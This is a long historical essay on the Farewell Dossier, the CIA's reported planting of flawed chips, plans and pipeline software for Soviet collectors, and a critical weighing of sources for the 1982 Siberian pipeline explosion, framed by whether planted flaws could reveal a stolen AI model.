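# The Farewell Dossier: flawed technology fed to Soviet collectors, and whether planted flaws could reveal a stolen AI model

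## How did the West learn what Soviet collectors wanted?

The Farewell Dossier is a collection of KGB documents that Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet engineer and intelligence officer, passed to French counterintelligence in 1981 and 1982. Farewell was his French code name. The Soviet Union had a programme for acquiring Western technology by theft and other means, and the documents showed who ran it, what it had obtained and what Soviet collectors still wanted. France shared the documents with the United States. According to American participants, the CIA used the list of wanted items to pass Soviet collectors chips, software and designs made to fail.

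A flaw planted in something a thief is about to steal can be useful in three ways. It can make the stolen thing break down or mislead the people who rely on it. It can make the thief distrust everything he has stolen, including the sound goods, if he finds out that somebody is planting flaws. Or it can do no harm but turn up later in the thief's own product, where the owner recognises it and knows that a theft has taken place. Gus Weiss, who proposed the American operation while on the staff of the National Security Council, made the case for the first two uses in his account of it, *Duping the Soviets* (1996). He had little need for planted flaws to detect theft, since Vetrov's papers already showed what the Soviets had taken.

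Owners of AI models today are interested in detecting theft. Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, and thieves can run the copy on their own machines, so the owner might learn of the theft only by recognising something in how the copy behaves.

### Suspicion without proof

Before 1981 a few American officials suspected an organised Soviet campaign but could not prove it. Détente, President Nixon's easing of relations in the early 1970s, brought Soviet delegations into American factories, and Weiss collected stories from these visits. On a tour of Boeing, one guest had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. An agricultural delegation of 100 included about thirty known or suspected intelligence officers. The heads of the Soviet computer industry obtained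 visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department too little time to object. When Weiss and his allies took these stories to the officials who set intelligence priorities, the officials replied that there was no evidence of a grand design, no sources and no interest.

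American policy had meanwhile given the Soviets a stronger reason to steal. In March 1974 Nixon approved export rules, based on a study Weiss had run, that barred the sale of the most powerful computers to Communist countries. Soviet engineers would now have to build such machines themselves, with whatever help espionage could give them. Western intelligence did not know how large the Soviet apparatus for collecting technology was.

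### From a ministry's request to a stolen sample

That apparatus dated from 1970, when the Soviet leadership set up Directorate T, the KGB department responsible for scientific and technical espionage. The officers abroad who collected for it were known as Line X. The most detailed public description of how they got their orders is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The New York Times covered its release on the front page in *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some Arms* (1985). The report has no named author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent a copy to an acquaintance and remarked in his *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar, a fairly clear hint that the CIA wrote it.

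Design bureaus in twelve Soviet industrial ministries, including those for aviation, electronics, missiles and shipbuilding, asked for particular Western documents or single pieces of hardware. Their requests went to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), a small group of top defence-industry executives who coordinated all Soviet weapons development. The VPK turned the requests into a list of collection requirements and controlled a fund of about half a billion rubles a year to pay for them. The Americans equated that sum to $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

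The requirements were specific. One entry from the mid-1970s, on behalf of the Ministry of the Radio Industry, was for technical documents on named models of the IBM 370 computer and operating-system data no older than 1974. The job went to the KGB, with IBM listed as the place to look. Another entry was for samples and documents of a cruise missile's computer memory, a part that Soviet industry had trouble making reliably. It had the highest priority because three ministries wanted it. Entries also had spending limits. The VPK set aside more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle and more than 1,250,000 for an MK 46 torpedo.

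The VPK then divided the list among its collectors. The KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, took the largest part, and at least four other Soviet agencies and the East European services took smaller shares. The KGB's Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, most of them trained scientists or engineers working under cover as science attachés or trade officials. The GRU had no comparable group of specialists, but all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad collected technology as part of their duties. For several ministries, including those responsible for missiles and communications equipment, the GRU probably filled between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB, so anyone watching only Line X would have missed much of the collection.

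The material the collectors brought home went back down the same chain. Directorate T evaluated what Line X had gathered, the State Committee for Science and Technology was the programme's central processor, and the ministries reported how much they had used each item. The programme had a planning cycle with targets, much like the rest of the Soviet economy. Each year the VPK added up the documents and samples received, the requirements met and the rubles saved, and sent the totals to the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee.

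Soviet collectors obtained about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Around 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified. The Soviets estimated that papers on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved five years of development. Some of the copying was very literal. Soviet engineers modelled their KR580IK80A microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and kept the American part number inside their own, although a part number has no function in a circuit.

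These figures should be treated with caution, because the Pentagon published them to persuade Western firms and governments to guard their technology better, and it conceded that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they reported. On the source of its Soviet budget data, it said only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Much of it probably came from Vetrov. AASSDN's *L'affaire Farewell selon le Colonel Patrick Ferrand* (2021), an account attributed to his French handler and published by an association of French secret-service veterans, says Vetrov's papers supplied the VPK's savings totals for 1976 to 1980, and the American report gives totals for the same five years. The report also identifies Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, and Manfred Rotsch, a planner at a West German aircraft firm, as Soviet agents. Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024)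 counts both among the agents whose careers Vetrov cut short.

Weiss estimated that the collectors met two-thirds to three-quarters of Line X's requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, relying on Soviet statistics, reported that about one-third of all VPK requirements were met, wholly or in part, in a year. These figures could both be right. If collectors satisfied a third of the open requests every year, then after three years they would have satisfied 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent, of any given batch. Alternatively, Weiss, writing some fifteen years after he had read the papers, may have had another statistic in mind, since the Soviet services and their East European partners accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the requirements fully met between 1976 and 1980. The one-third figure is safer to use because its period and base are clear. At that rate, roughly 2,300 of the more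 than 3,500 requirements that the VPK issued each year in the early 1980s would have remained open.

### Vetrov and the French

From 1965 to 1970, Vetrov served in Paris, where his job was to buy or steal technology useful to the Soviet military. According to Oleson, he drove drunk into a light pole in the summer of 1970 and called his friend Jacques Prévost for help. Prévost was a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF who also worked with the DST, the French counterespionage service. He helped Vetrov hide the accident from the Soviet embassy. AASSDN reports that the French then made a first, unsuccessful approach to Vetrov, and that his later posting to Canada ended early because his superiors had discovered some misconduct.

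Vetrov ended up working in Directorate T in Moscow. Weiss writes that he evaluated the material collectors sent in. According to the French account, he prepared the most advanced files for the leadership's approval before collection began. If the French account is right, he saw requests before they were approved, which would help explain why his papers were so informative about what the Soviets lacked. Secret documents taken from their safes stayed in his office for several days before going on to someone else.

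Vetrov's motives remain in dispute. Weiss calls them ideological. Oleson suspects frustration with the Soviet system and perhaps a personal grudge, and the French account mentions that his chiefs ignored a report on how to improve the service. The Russian journalist Sergei Kostin, who wrote the biography *Farewell* (2011) with Eric Raynaud, found nothing in Vetrov's conduct to suggest that he was secretly fighting communism, and wrote that people who had known him laughed at the idea. The dispute hardly affects the value of the documents, because Vetrov could have photographed genuine files whatever his motive.

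In 1980 Vetrov got back in touch with Prévost and offered to spy for the DST. The DST worked inside France and knew little about running an agent in Moscow, but Oleson explains that Vetrov chose it because he believed the KGB had penetrated the French foreign-intelligence service. In *Farewell*, Ferrant dates the first handover in Moscow to March 1981, while Oleson says the spying began in April. A French businessman met Vetrov first, and then a military attaché and his wife, who swapped shopping baskets with him in a market. The CIA supplied a miniature camera and, according to Oleson, helped the French watch for KGB surveillance, but AASSDN says the Americans had no part in handling Vetrov in Moscow.

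The material included a list of the Soviet organisations that took part in technical collection, and Directorate T's own summaries of its goals, achievements and unfilled objectives. About 70 per cent of it concerned the United States. Its size is uncertain. Weiss gives 4,000 documents and the handler's account nearly 4,000, while Oleson gives some 4,000 pages, which could be a much smaller haul. *La véritable portée de l'affaire Farewell* (2009), by CF2R, a French research centre, and AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l'affaire Farewell ?* (2021) both give nearly 3,000 documents. The latter reports on a Paris colloquium whose speakers included Raymond Nart, who had directed the case at the DST. AASSDN, a veterans' association, has published both document counts, and there is no obvious way to choose between them.

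Vetrov also exposed Soviet intelligence officers. Weiss writes that he identified more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations and provided over 100 leads to the sources they had recruited. Oleson gives 250 officers on one page and more than 200 on another. The handler's account gives the most exact figures, 222 officers under diplomatic cover and 70 clandestine agents of Directorate T. Those add up to 292, close to the "nearly 300" officers that the Pentagon said were abroad, though that may be coincidence. Vetrov did not know the names of the Westerners who spied for Moscow and could only help describe them.

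### Ottawa, and a stabbing in Moscow

François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981 and brought Communists into his government, which chilled relations with Washington. At the Ottawa economic summit that July, he privately told Ronald Reagan about the source and offered him the intelligence. The papers reached the CIA through Vice President Bush. When Weiss was given access, they confirmed his worst fear, that Soviet military and civilian industry based their research largely on Western work. The CIA set up a centre for technology transfer, which had previously been one of its lowest priorities. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to the director, William Casey, that the CIA use the Soviets' list against them.

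Some people later doubted that the source was real. Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would pass the papers on, and the head of the DST lost his post in 1985. Weiss calls the suspicion mistaken. Others in Paris suspected a Soviet trick, but AASSDN raises a good objection by asking what larger aim could have led Moscow to sacrifice its own networks. The papers exposed working officers and agents across the West, and no known Soviet gain from such a trick would have outweighed that loss.

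Vetrov, the source, stopped coming to his meetings after February 1982, either before Weiss saw Casey or within weeks afterward. He had stabbed a man to death in Moscow and wounded a woman. Weiss and Oleson say the dead man was a KGB officer. In Oleson's version, the man knocked on the window of the car where Vetrov sat with his mistress, a KGB secretary, and Vetrov thought he was being arrested. In the version that AASSDN treats as official, the victim was a policeman, and the mistress had found stolen documents in Vetrov's jacket and was blackmailing him. A court sentenced Vetrov to twelve years for the killing. The DST learned of his arrest only that autumn, from the Americans.

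The KGB discovered the espionage afterwards. Weiss says the murder investigation exposed it, while Oleson says it was an incautious letter to Vetrov's wife. AASSDN dates the discovery to April 1983, after France had expelled 47 Soviet officials. The sources also disagree about when Vetrov was executed. Weiss gives 1983 and Oleson January 1983, but the KGB could not have shot him for treason in January if it only learned of the treason in April. The French defence library's catalogue entry for Nart and Debain's *L'affaire Farewell* (2013), an insider history, gives his dates as 1932 to 1985. The public sources do not settle whether the January or the April date is wrong.

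### What an unfilled request is worth

A record of past thefts is useful for assessing damage and catching spies. Many of the stolen reports in the dossier showed when and where they were written, which helped investigators find out who had leaked them. Such a record is much less useful for deception, because nobody can alter material that is already in Moscow.

An open request named something that Soviet engineers wanted but had not been able to get, so they were less likely to own a genuine example to compare with a doctored one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* similarly observed that Vetrov had given NATO its first accurate picture of what the Soviets did not have. The VPK's form supplied nearly everything else a deceiver would need to know. The requesting ministry showed what the item was for, and therefore which defect would do damage. The priority and spending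 limit showed how eager the buyer was. The entry named the agency that would collect the item, usually the firm where it would look, and sometimes even the employee who had it. A deceiver could put the altered article where the collector was already going and wait for him to take it, which would look much less suspicious than an unsolicited offer.

The list was an imperfect guide. Most of the documents the Soviets gathered were unclassified, and a false document is less likely to deceive an engineer who can check it against a published one. The Soviets might also have partly filled a request that was still open, and so already have some real samples. The list went out of date, because the VPK issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed requirements every year and Vetrov's deliveries stopped at about the time Casey heard the proposal. The CIA therefore had to plan its deception without further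 updates from him, although two-thirds of requirements went unmet in a given year, so many of them would have stayed current for some time.

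## What did the CIA plant, and how did it reach the Soviets?

Before the Farewell Dossier, American officials could do little about Line X except stop the shipments they happened to catch. In one case Weiss describes, the Commerce Department found that the Soviets were using a dummy corporation to get an embargoed computer. Officials intercepted the shipping container and put sandbags in it, along with a note Weiss thought too rude to quote. The Soviets would have noticed the trick as soon as they opened the container.

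In January 1982, Weiss met with Casey and proposed that the CIA supply its own versions of the things Line X still wanted. The goods would seem genuine when they arrived in the Soviet Union but would fail later. Weiss believed the plan would do damage even if the KGB discovered it, and Casey liked the idea.

Casey had few ideas for using Vetrov's papers. According to Oleson, CIA analysts had spent months looking for a way to exploit them, and some officials had argued for the usual response, expelling the Soviet officers. The columnist William Safire, who knew Weiss from their time in government, wrote in a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2004) that Weiss advised against deporting them. That advice fits the plan, since officers sent home could not have collected altered goods.

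The other main account comes from Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who worked with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. In *Tech sabotage during the Cold War*, an excerpt from his 2004 memoir *At the Abyss*, Reed writes that Weiss presented the plan to Casey in December 1981 and that Casey took it to President Reagan in January. The one-month difference between the accounts is minor, and both dates probably come from Weiss, since Reed was working from his unpublished notes.

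Reagan approved the plan in a private meeting. Oleson writes that Casey then briefed the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the director of the FBI, but deliberately told nobody in Congress or anyone else at the State Department. Casey also kept it from James Baker, the White House chief of staff, and Baker's deputy Michael Deaver, because they favoured détente and could have stopped the operation by talking to Reagan or leaking it.

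### Passing the test and failing later

Soviet users tested stolen parts before relying on them. Reed writes that the altered chips could pass these tests and would fail only sporadically in service. Neither he nor Weiss explains how the engineers managed this.

Suppose, for illustration, that each chip makes an error at random, on average once in 10,000 hours. An inspector who runs 100 chips for a day accumulates 2,400 chip-hours, and his chance of seeing no fault is e^(−0.24), or about 79 per cent. Yet a machine containing 500 of these chips would go wrong about every 20 hours. If the inspector tests 1,000 chips for a day, his chance of seeing no fault drops to about 9 per cent, but he would see only two or three faults on average and might well blame careless manufacture.

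A built-in delay would get past the inspector more reliably, because a chip that counts its own operations and misbehaves only after a set number will pass any shorter test. Reed has spoken of chips that ran for 10 million cycles before giving false signals. If he meant clock cycles, the delay was much too short, because an Intel 8080 running at two million cycles a second would have reached 10 million in five seconds. The figure makes sense only if it counts something slower, such as the number of times a machine repeats a task. A fixed delay also makes the sabotage easier to suspect, because chips that all fail at the same age look less like ordinary bad chips than ones that fail at random.

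False signals are more useful to a saboteur than outright failure. An engineer can find and replace a dead chip, but if a chip occasionally gives a wrong answer, he may spend weeks looking for the error in his own wiring or software.

Soviet engineers copied chips as well as installing them, as they had with Intel's 8080A. A faithful copy could carry a flaw in the circuit's layout into Soviet production, but not a flaw in the original's materials, such as a weak joint. Weiss writes only that contrived chips found their way into Soviet military equipment, which could mean stolen originals or Soviet copies.

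Engineers cannot bench-test plans or technical data, so they can check them only by calculation and against what they already know. A false paper on stealth aircraft would therefore have been easier to pass off as real than a false plan for a chemical plant.

### From the list to the collector

Casey told the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine arm, to set up a task force. Weiss writes that its leader and his colleagues studied Vetrov's papers, export licence applications and other intelligence, then worked out how to get altered products into the KGB's hands. Weiss does not say how they used the applications. A licence application names the product, seller, buyer and destination, so officers who already knew what a Soviet ministry wanted probably looked for suspicious buyers asking for the same thing.

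American companies helped prepare the goods. Weiss was well placed to ask them because he had been contacting chief executives to warn them about Soviet collection. He also had allies inside the government. Alex French's 2020 article in *Wired*, which Oleson quotes at length, describes an informal group of about thirty technologists, scientists and intelligence analysts that Weiss had assembled years earlier from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and several other bodies. Weiss called the group the American Tradecraft Society.

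The FBI handled the operation inside the United States and the CIA handled it overseas. The overseas part was probably large. Soviet collectors often got American technology from the Japanese and European offices of American firms. Oleson, citing the historian Christopher Andrew and the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin, reports that East European services supplied about half of Line X's material. An altered machine might therefore have passed through a European port and an East German buyer before it reached Moscow.

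Reed said in an interview that the United States did not contaminate technology it sold abroad, and that Farewell involved goods the Soviets were stealing. Selling defective products could also have harmed innocent customers and the companies whose names were on them.

Reed says shipments began within a few months of Reagan's approval, and the French expulsions came in the spring of 1983, so the CIA had perhaps a year to send flawed technology through Line X in France. Other governments expelled about 150 more Line X officers over the following year, by Oleson's count, and the KGB withdrew another 200 before anyone could arrest or expel them. GRU officers offered another route, and Weiss notes that some of them escaped exposure.

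### Who learned it from whom

The first public report appeared in March 1986, when the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology* described a deception programme run by the Pentagon and the CIA. *The Nation* (1986), a news column in the Los Angeles Times, summarised the report on 18 March. Officials involved had told *Aviation Week* that the programme covered 15 to 20 projects, including the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, Reagan's planned missile defence), the Air Force's stealth fighter and bomber, and the Navy's Advanced Tactical Aircraft.

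Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers*, citing the same article, reported that the Defense Department had deliberately misstated publicly available performance standards and other technical data for over two years, on subjects including high-speed microchips, stealth and perhaps SDI. Both summaries describe false information, and neither mentions a chip or machine built to fail.

Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1995) disclosed more about the flawed technology, and Weiss published his article the next year. Weiss credits *Aviation Week* in his text and cites four pages of Schweizer in a note, so he may have taken some of his list of planted goods from published sources. A former official writing for a CIA journal had good reason to do that, because repeating public information would reveal nothing new. Weiss and Schweizer therefore cannot safely count as two independent witnesses, at least until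 someone identifies Schweizer's informants.

Reed had no direct part in the operation. He joined the National Security Council staff in January 1982, according to *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Moscow Times, so he arrived after the December meeting he describes. The CIA approved publication of his details, according to the same report, but this shows only that the agency did not object to the text, not that it confirmed it. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the book came out, so nobody could question him about what Reed had drawn from his notes.

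Later writers drew on the same material. Safire relied on Reed. French had access to an unpublished monograph that Weiss had given to friends and colleagues. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, recommended French's article but doubted the pipeline explosion that Reed describes; Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, added no evidence of his own. Oleson used all three accounts, and his list of planted goods repeats Reed's sentence about erratic chips and Safire's about stealth designs almost word for word. Half a dozen articles report sabotaged chips, but the reports that can be traced originate with Weiss.

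A few witnesses may be independent of him. Oleson cites a 2006 interview with Jan Herring, a former CIA officer, for the claim that the task force bypassed senior CIA officials who doubted the plan. If Herring knew this from his own work, his account supports the existence of the task force, though Oleson does not cite him for any particular planted item. David Major, a former senior FBI representative on the National Security Council, wrote an unpublished paper on the case in 1999, but Oleson uses it for Vetrov's story and for policy, not for the planted goods. Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, discussed his time in office in the Miller Center's *Richard Allen Oral History*, recorded in 2002. He held the post for only the administration's first year, so he could have known about the dossier's arrival but would have left before the shipments began.

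Neither Reed nor Oleson cites a declassified file on the planting. Reed says nobody wrote memoranda about the meeting with Reagan or the project as a whole, because intelligence officials distrusted the council's new computer network. This is hard to accept for the whole project, since private companies had to alter products for it. But if the White House kept no memoranda, the Reagan Library would have little to release. The CIA's review board required cuts to Oleson's 2024 article, even though he used only public sources.

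Weiss is a credible source on the proposal because he read the dossier and took the plan to Casey. The CIA published his account in its own journal, and Oleson adds that Weiss and the CIA team received awards at the White House. Weiss is a weaker source on what happened inside the Soviet Union, because other people ran the operation and the CIA had lost Vetrov before the goods had time to fail. Someone else would have had to report that a chip had reached a Soviet weapon or that a factory had lost output, and Weiss does not say who did.

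### The reported items

The accounts describe several kinds of planted material besides turbines and control software for a gas pipeline. They describe the chips in the most detail, but only Weiss and writers who used his work report them. The closest outside support comes from Time, which mentions false data about microchips rather than planted chips.

The chip tester is the most interesting item from a saboteur's point of view because it could spread damage to chips the CIA had never touched. In *The Fifty-Year Wound*, which Oleson quotes in a footnote, former Georgetown professor Derek Leebaert writes that the president of Texas Instruments agreed to let the Soviets intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam. Engineers had modified it to work properly for a few months, long enough for the Soviets to trust it. If it then gave wrong results, it could pass bad chips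 and reject good ones. It would also make the flawed chips the CIA had planted harder to detect.

Leebaert names a company, its president and a port, so a researcher has far more to check in his account than in Weiss's. Oleson gives no second source for the story. Leebaert later wrote an article about Weiss, so Weiss may have been his source for this story too, but the footnote doesn't settle it.

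Weiss also reports that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He does not name the sites, give a year or say what was wrong with the plans. He was writing fourteen years after the proposal, so there was time for such a scheme to work. But in the same article he describes Soviet plants as badly organised, with poor quality control, so the disruptions could have had other causes. To attribute them to the plans, an investigator would need to know which defect caused which stoppage. Reed gives equally little detail about the fake software he says disrupted factory output.

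The evidence is strongest for the false data on weapons. *Aviation Week* reported it ten years before Weiss did, while the programme was still running, and its sources were officials who took part. The method also suited collectors who gathered mostly unclassified documents, because a false figure in a public document could reach a Soviet ministry without an agent carrying it. But American readers saw the same figures. *Time* pointed out that the programme was also deceiving Congress and the public, and four senators took the matter to a Senate select committee.

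Weiss says this was the operation he had proposed, but that is less certain. A programme that had been running for "more than two years" in March 1986 may not have begun in 1982, and the Pentagon could have falsified its published data without seeing Vetrov's list.

| Reported item | Who reports it, and when | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips that fail in service | Weiss, 1996; Reed, 2004, from Weiss's notes | None known; Time in 1986 had only false data about microchips |
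| Texas Instruments chip tester | Leebaert, quoted by Oleson in 2024 | None known; Leebaert's own source is unclear |
| Plans for chemical plants and a tractor factory | Weiss, 1996, possibly following Schweizer | None known |
| Software that disrupted factories | Reed, 2004, from Weiss's notes | None known |
| Misleading data on stealth, space defence and tactical aircraft | *Aviation Week*, 1986, as summarised by the Los Angeles Times and Time; Weiss, 1996 | Yes: *Aviation Week* quoted officials in the programme |
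| Rejected design for a space shuttle | Weiss, 1996; Oleson, 2024 | None known |

### The Soviet space shuttle

Weiss ends his list by stating, in one sentence, that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design. His only note that fits this claim records a conversation with James Fletcher, the administrator of NASA, without a date or details. Because the sentence follows a list of planted goods, readers have taken it to mean that the CIA supplied the design, and Oleson includes the shuttle among the operation's shipments.

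The dates make that very unlikely. The Soviet government approved its shuttle programme in 1976, six years before Weiss went to see Casey, and its engineers had settled the vehicle's general shape by the time any shipment could have begun. Fletcher probably wouldn't have known about such a shipment either, because he was out of office when the operation started. He ran NASA from 1971 to 1977 and again from 1986.

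The Soviet shuttle, *Buran*, flew once, in November 1988, contrary to Oleson's claim that it never flew. The design worked on that flight. The orbiter circled the Earth twice without a crew and landed automatically. It looked very much like NASA's shuttle, although the Soviets put the main engines on the launch rocket instead of the orbiter. If NASA had rejected some version of that layout, Soviet engineers could have read about it in the open literature.

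The CIA could still have planted false data about smaller parts of the shuttle. The Soviets certainly wanted such data, since the American shuttle's control system was on their list. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB only that the Americans might be feeding it shuttle data. Oleson's source for this is a YouTube documentary.

One official document that touches on the subject is a letter, since declassified, in which a CIA official told a correspondent, apparently at NASA, that the CIA was preparing a list of Soviet requirements related to NASA. He expected the Soviets to go after major new NASA technologies as they decided which American systems to copy. The CIA was therefore matching Soviet requests to NASA's work, much as Weiss had proposed, but the remedy the official praised was restricting sensitive data so that less of it reached the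 Soviets.

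## Did planted software blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982?

Reed's 2004 memoir made the American operation famous because of one episode that Weiss had left out of his article. Reed wrote that the CIA altered the control software for a Soviet gas pipeline, that the software drove the pressure too high, and that the pipeline exploded with the force of a small nuclear weapon. Some writers have since called this the first cyberattack. The evidence for Reed's account is poor, and the reported dates are hard to reconcile with the pipeline's history.

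### The story and how it grew

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was preparing to build a 4,500-kilometre pipeline to supply Western Europe with gas. It would run from the Urengoi gas field in western Siberia to Uzhgorod, near the Soviet Union's western border. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs stations along its route where turbine-driven compressors push the gas onward. Soviet officials wanted a computer system to control the compressors, valves and storage sites.

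The National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified documents, presents Reed's description of what happened next at length in a blog post, *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*. In his account, Soviet pipeline officials asked for the software in the United States and were refused. The KGB then sent an officer to steal it from a Canadian supplier. American intelligence knew from Vetrov's papers that the officer was coming, and altered the software with the help of some Canadians before he got it.

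The altered program was supposed to work normally at first. In an interview Oleson quotes, Reed said the Soviets checked it, found nothing wrong and ran it for four or five months. The program then made the pumps and compressors carry out a pressure test far above the normal level. Programmers call such hidden instructions a logic bomb because they do damage only on a set date or when a set condition is met. Reed said the Americans had expected leaks all the way from Siberia to Germany, but the welds blew apart instead.

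According to Reed, American infrared satellites detected the explosion. NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, feared it was seeing a missile launch or a small nuclear explosion. The Air Force's intelligence chief estimated the blast at three kilotons, equal to 3,000 tons of TNT, but was puzzled that satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions had registered no electromagnetic pulse. Weiss then told his colleagues on the National Security Council staff not to worry.

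Safire's column, as the Taipei Times reprinted it, also quotes Reed as saying that Weiss took another twenty years to tell him why. So Reed could have known in 1982 about an alarm and Weiss's reassurance, but the link between the alarm and the software rests on what Weiss told him around 2002.

Safire brought the story to a large audience in February 2004, a few weeks before Reed's book came out, and dated the blast to June 1982. Weiner (2007) told a slightly different version in *A Brilliant Plan*, an excerpt from his history of the CIA. In his account, Washington refused to sell the Soviets the software but quietly steered them toward a Canadian company, and the CIA and the Canadians conspired to let a Line X officer steal it. Oleson notes that nobody has confirmed the steering. Weiner also has the software raising the pressure slowly, whereas Reed describes a sudden order to run a test.

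Weiner's notes to this passage cite Weiss's article and Richard Allen's 2002 interview. Neither provides much support for the pipeline story. In the words Weiner quotes, Allen mentions bad computer technology and bad oil-drilling technology, but no pipeline. Weiss wrote only that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. He did not mention a Canadian company, altered pipeline software or an explosion.

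Secrecy might explain the omission. Intelligence agencies are often reluctant to reveal what a foreign partner did for them, and the CIA could have asked Weiss in 1996 to leave out Canada's part, then allowed Reed to publish it eight years later. But Weiss could have mentioned an explosion without mentioning Canada. He was writing to show how well the operation had worked, and a blast visible from space would have been his best example.

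### Could the software have been running in time?

Weiss proposed the plan to Casey in January 1982, or in December 1981 if Reed's date is right. If the software ran for four or five months before it did any harm, the Soviets would have had to start using it in January or February for a blast in June. Casey was taking the idea to Reagan in those weeks.

Reed was vaguer than Safire, dating the explosion to the summer of 1982 in the Washington Post interview that The Moscow Times reprinted. If the blast came at the end of August, the Soviets could have started the software as late as April. Before then, the CIA would have had to get the program, write and test the hidden instructions, put the altered version in the Canadian company and wait for the KGB officer to take it. The Soviets would then have had to check it, fit it to their own equipment and install it. Four months is very little time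 for all that, especially since Oleson writes that the operation started in early 1982 and that the first shipments of any kind began within a few months.

A National Security Archive post puts the explosion around Halloween 1982, which would leave until June to get the software running. That is the only reported date that gives the CIA a reasonable amount of time. But the post cites no source for it, and the date contradicts Reed's statement that the blast happened in summer.

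No account describes a CIA sabotage project before Weiss made his proposal. The agency had the dossier from August 1981 and could have gained time by starting earlier, but its analysts spent the months before the proposal looking for a way to use the papers.

The construction schedule is a bigger problem for the sabotage story. The fullest timetable comes from *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*, an online newsletter article that is very hostile to American policy. Construction began in mid-1982. By 15 July 1983 workers had laid all the pipe and were starting to install 40 compressors. The first gas reached Europe in January 1984. The article's hostility calls for some caution, but the 1984 opening is well established. The article also treats the sabotage as real in several places, so its writer had no reason to invent dates that undermine the story.

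The pipeline opened in 1984, so it could not have been running smoothly for months in 1982. It had neither gas nor working compressors at the time. Some of the compressors were still in Western Europe on 26 August 1982, when the firm Dresser France loaded them, under French police guard, onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. Reagan had extended American sanctions to foreign subsidiaries and licensees that June to stop such deliveries, and the Commerce Department revoked Dresser France's export licence before the ship sailed.

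The Soviets finished the pipeline in eighteen months instead of the planned five years. The National Security Archive's post describes an explosion that vaporised a large segment of the newly built pipeline when construction had been under way for only a few months. It would be surprising if the builders had lost so much of it and still finished so far ahead of schedule.

Reed could be right about the sabotage even if he had the wrong pipeline. The Soviet Union already had other gas lines, some running from Urengoi to Russian cities and some carrying exports from older fields, and the stolen software might have gone to one of those. But this would change the story considerably, because Reed, Safire and Weiner all tie the software to the new export project, and Reed says the purpose was partly to cut the Soviet Union's earnings from gas sales to the West. Damage to a domestic line would have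 had little effect on those earnings.

The estimates of financial loss have the same weakness. Weiner says the explosion cost Moscow millions. Oleson says it interrupted deliveries to Western buyers, cost billions in hard currency, and hurt France economically through the loss of gas. His account relies partly on a YouTube documentary. The new line had not opened in 1982, so it had no deliveries to interrupt and was earning nothing. If the explosion had cut an older export line, West Germany, Italy and France would have noticed the missing gas, yet none of these accounts cites an importer's complaint or a figure for the shortfall.

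### How software could break a pipe

Pipeline control software reads the pressure at points along the line and adjusts the compressors and valves to keep it within limits. A saboteur could make the software close a valve while the compressors upstream kept running, so that gas built up behind the valve. He could also raise the target pressure, so that the software itself drove the pressure up. Reed's pressure test would be a good disguise, because an engineer who found instructions for raising the pressure might assume they were meant for a test.

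Computer specialists have disagreed about whether the Soviets would have caught planted software. CITP's *Safire*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls such sabotage definitely possible, whether or not Safire's story was true, because anyone who runs dangerous equipment on other people's software has to trust them. Crawford (2013), *The war that isn’t going to happen*, a review of a book by the war-studies scholar Thomas Rid, reports that technology experts thought a logic bomb would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of 1982.

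Soviet engineers could have read a short program line by line if the KGB stole the version its programmers wrote. Reading it would have been much harder if they had only the version a computer runs, which is a long string of machine instructions. In either case, they would probably have had to study the program closely to adapt a Canadian company's system to a Soviet pipeline. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told The Moscow Times that the service checked its secret purchases thoroughly, but he did not describe the checks.

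Even if nobody detected the software, it would have had to overcome physical limits. A compressor can raise gas pressure only so far. Large pipelines normally have relief valves and cut-off switches that work without instructions from a central computer, and builders leave a margin between normal working pressure and the pressure that would burst a sound pipe. The sabotage could still have worked on a badly built line with neglected safety equipment, and Soviet builders did have quality problems. Reed's account of many welds blowing apart is harder to accept. A crack can travel a long way along a gas pipe, but once the pipe breaks, gas rushes out and the pressure nearby falls, reducing the strain on other welds.

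The figure of three kilotons, about 12.6 trillion joules, is more plausible than it sounds. Burning a cubic metre of natural gas releases roughly 36 million joules, so 350,000 cubic metres would be enough. The finished export line could carry 32 billion cubic metres a year, or about 350,000 every six minutes.

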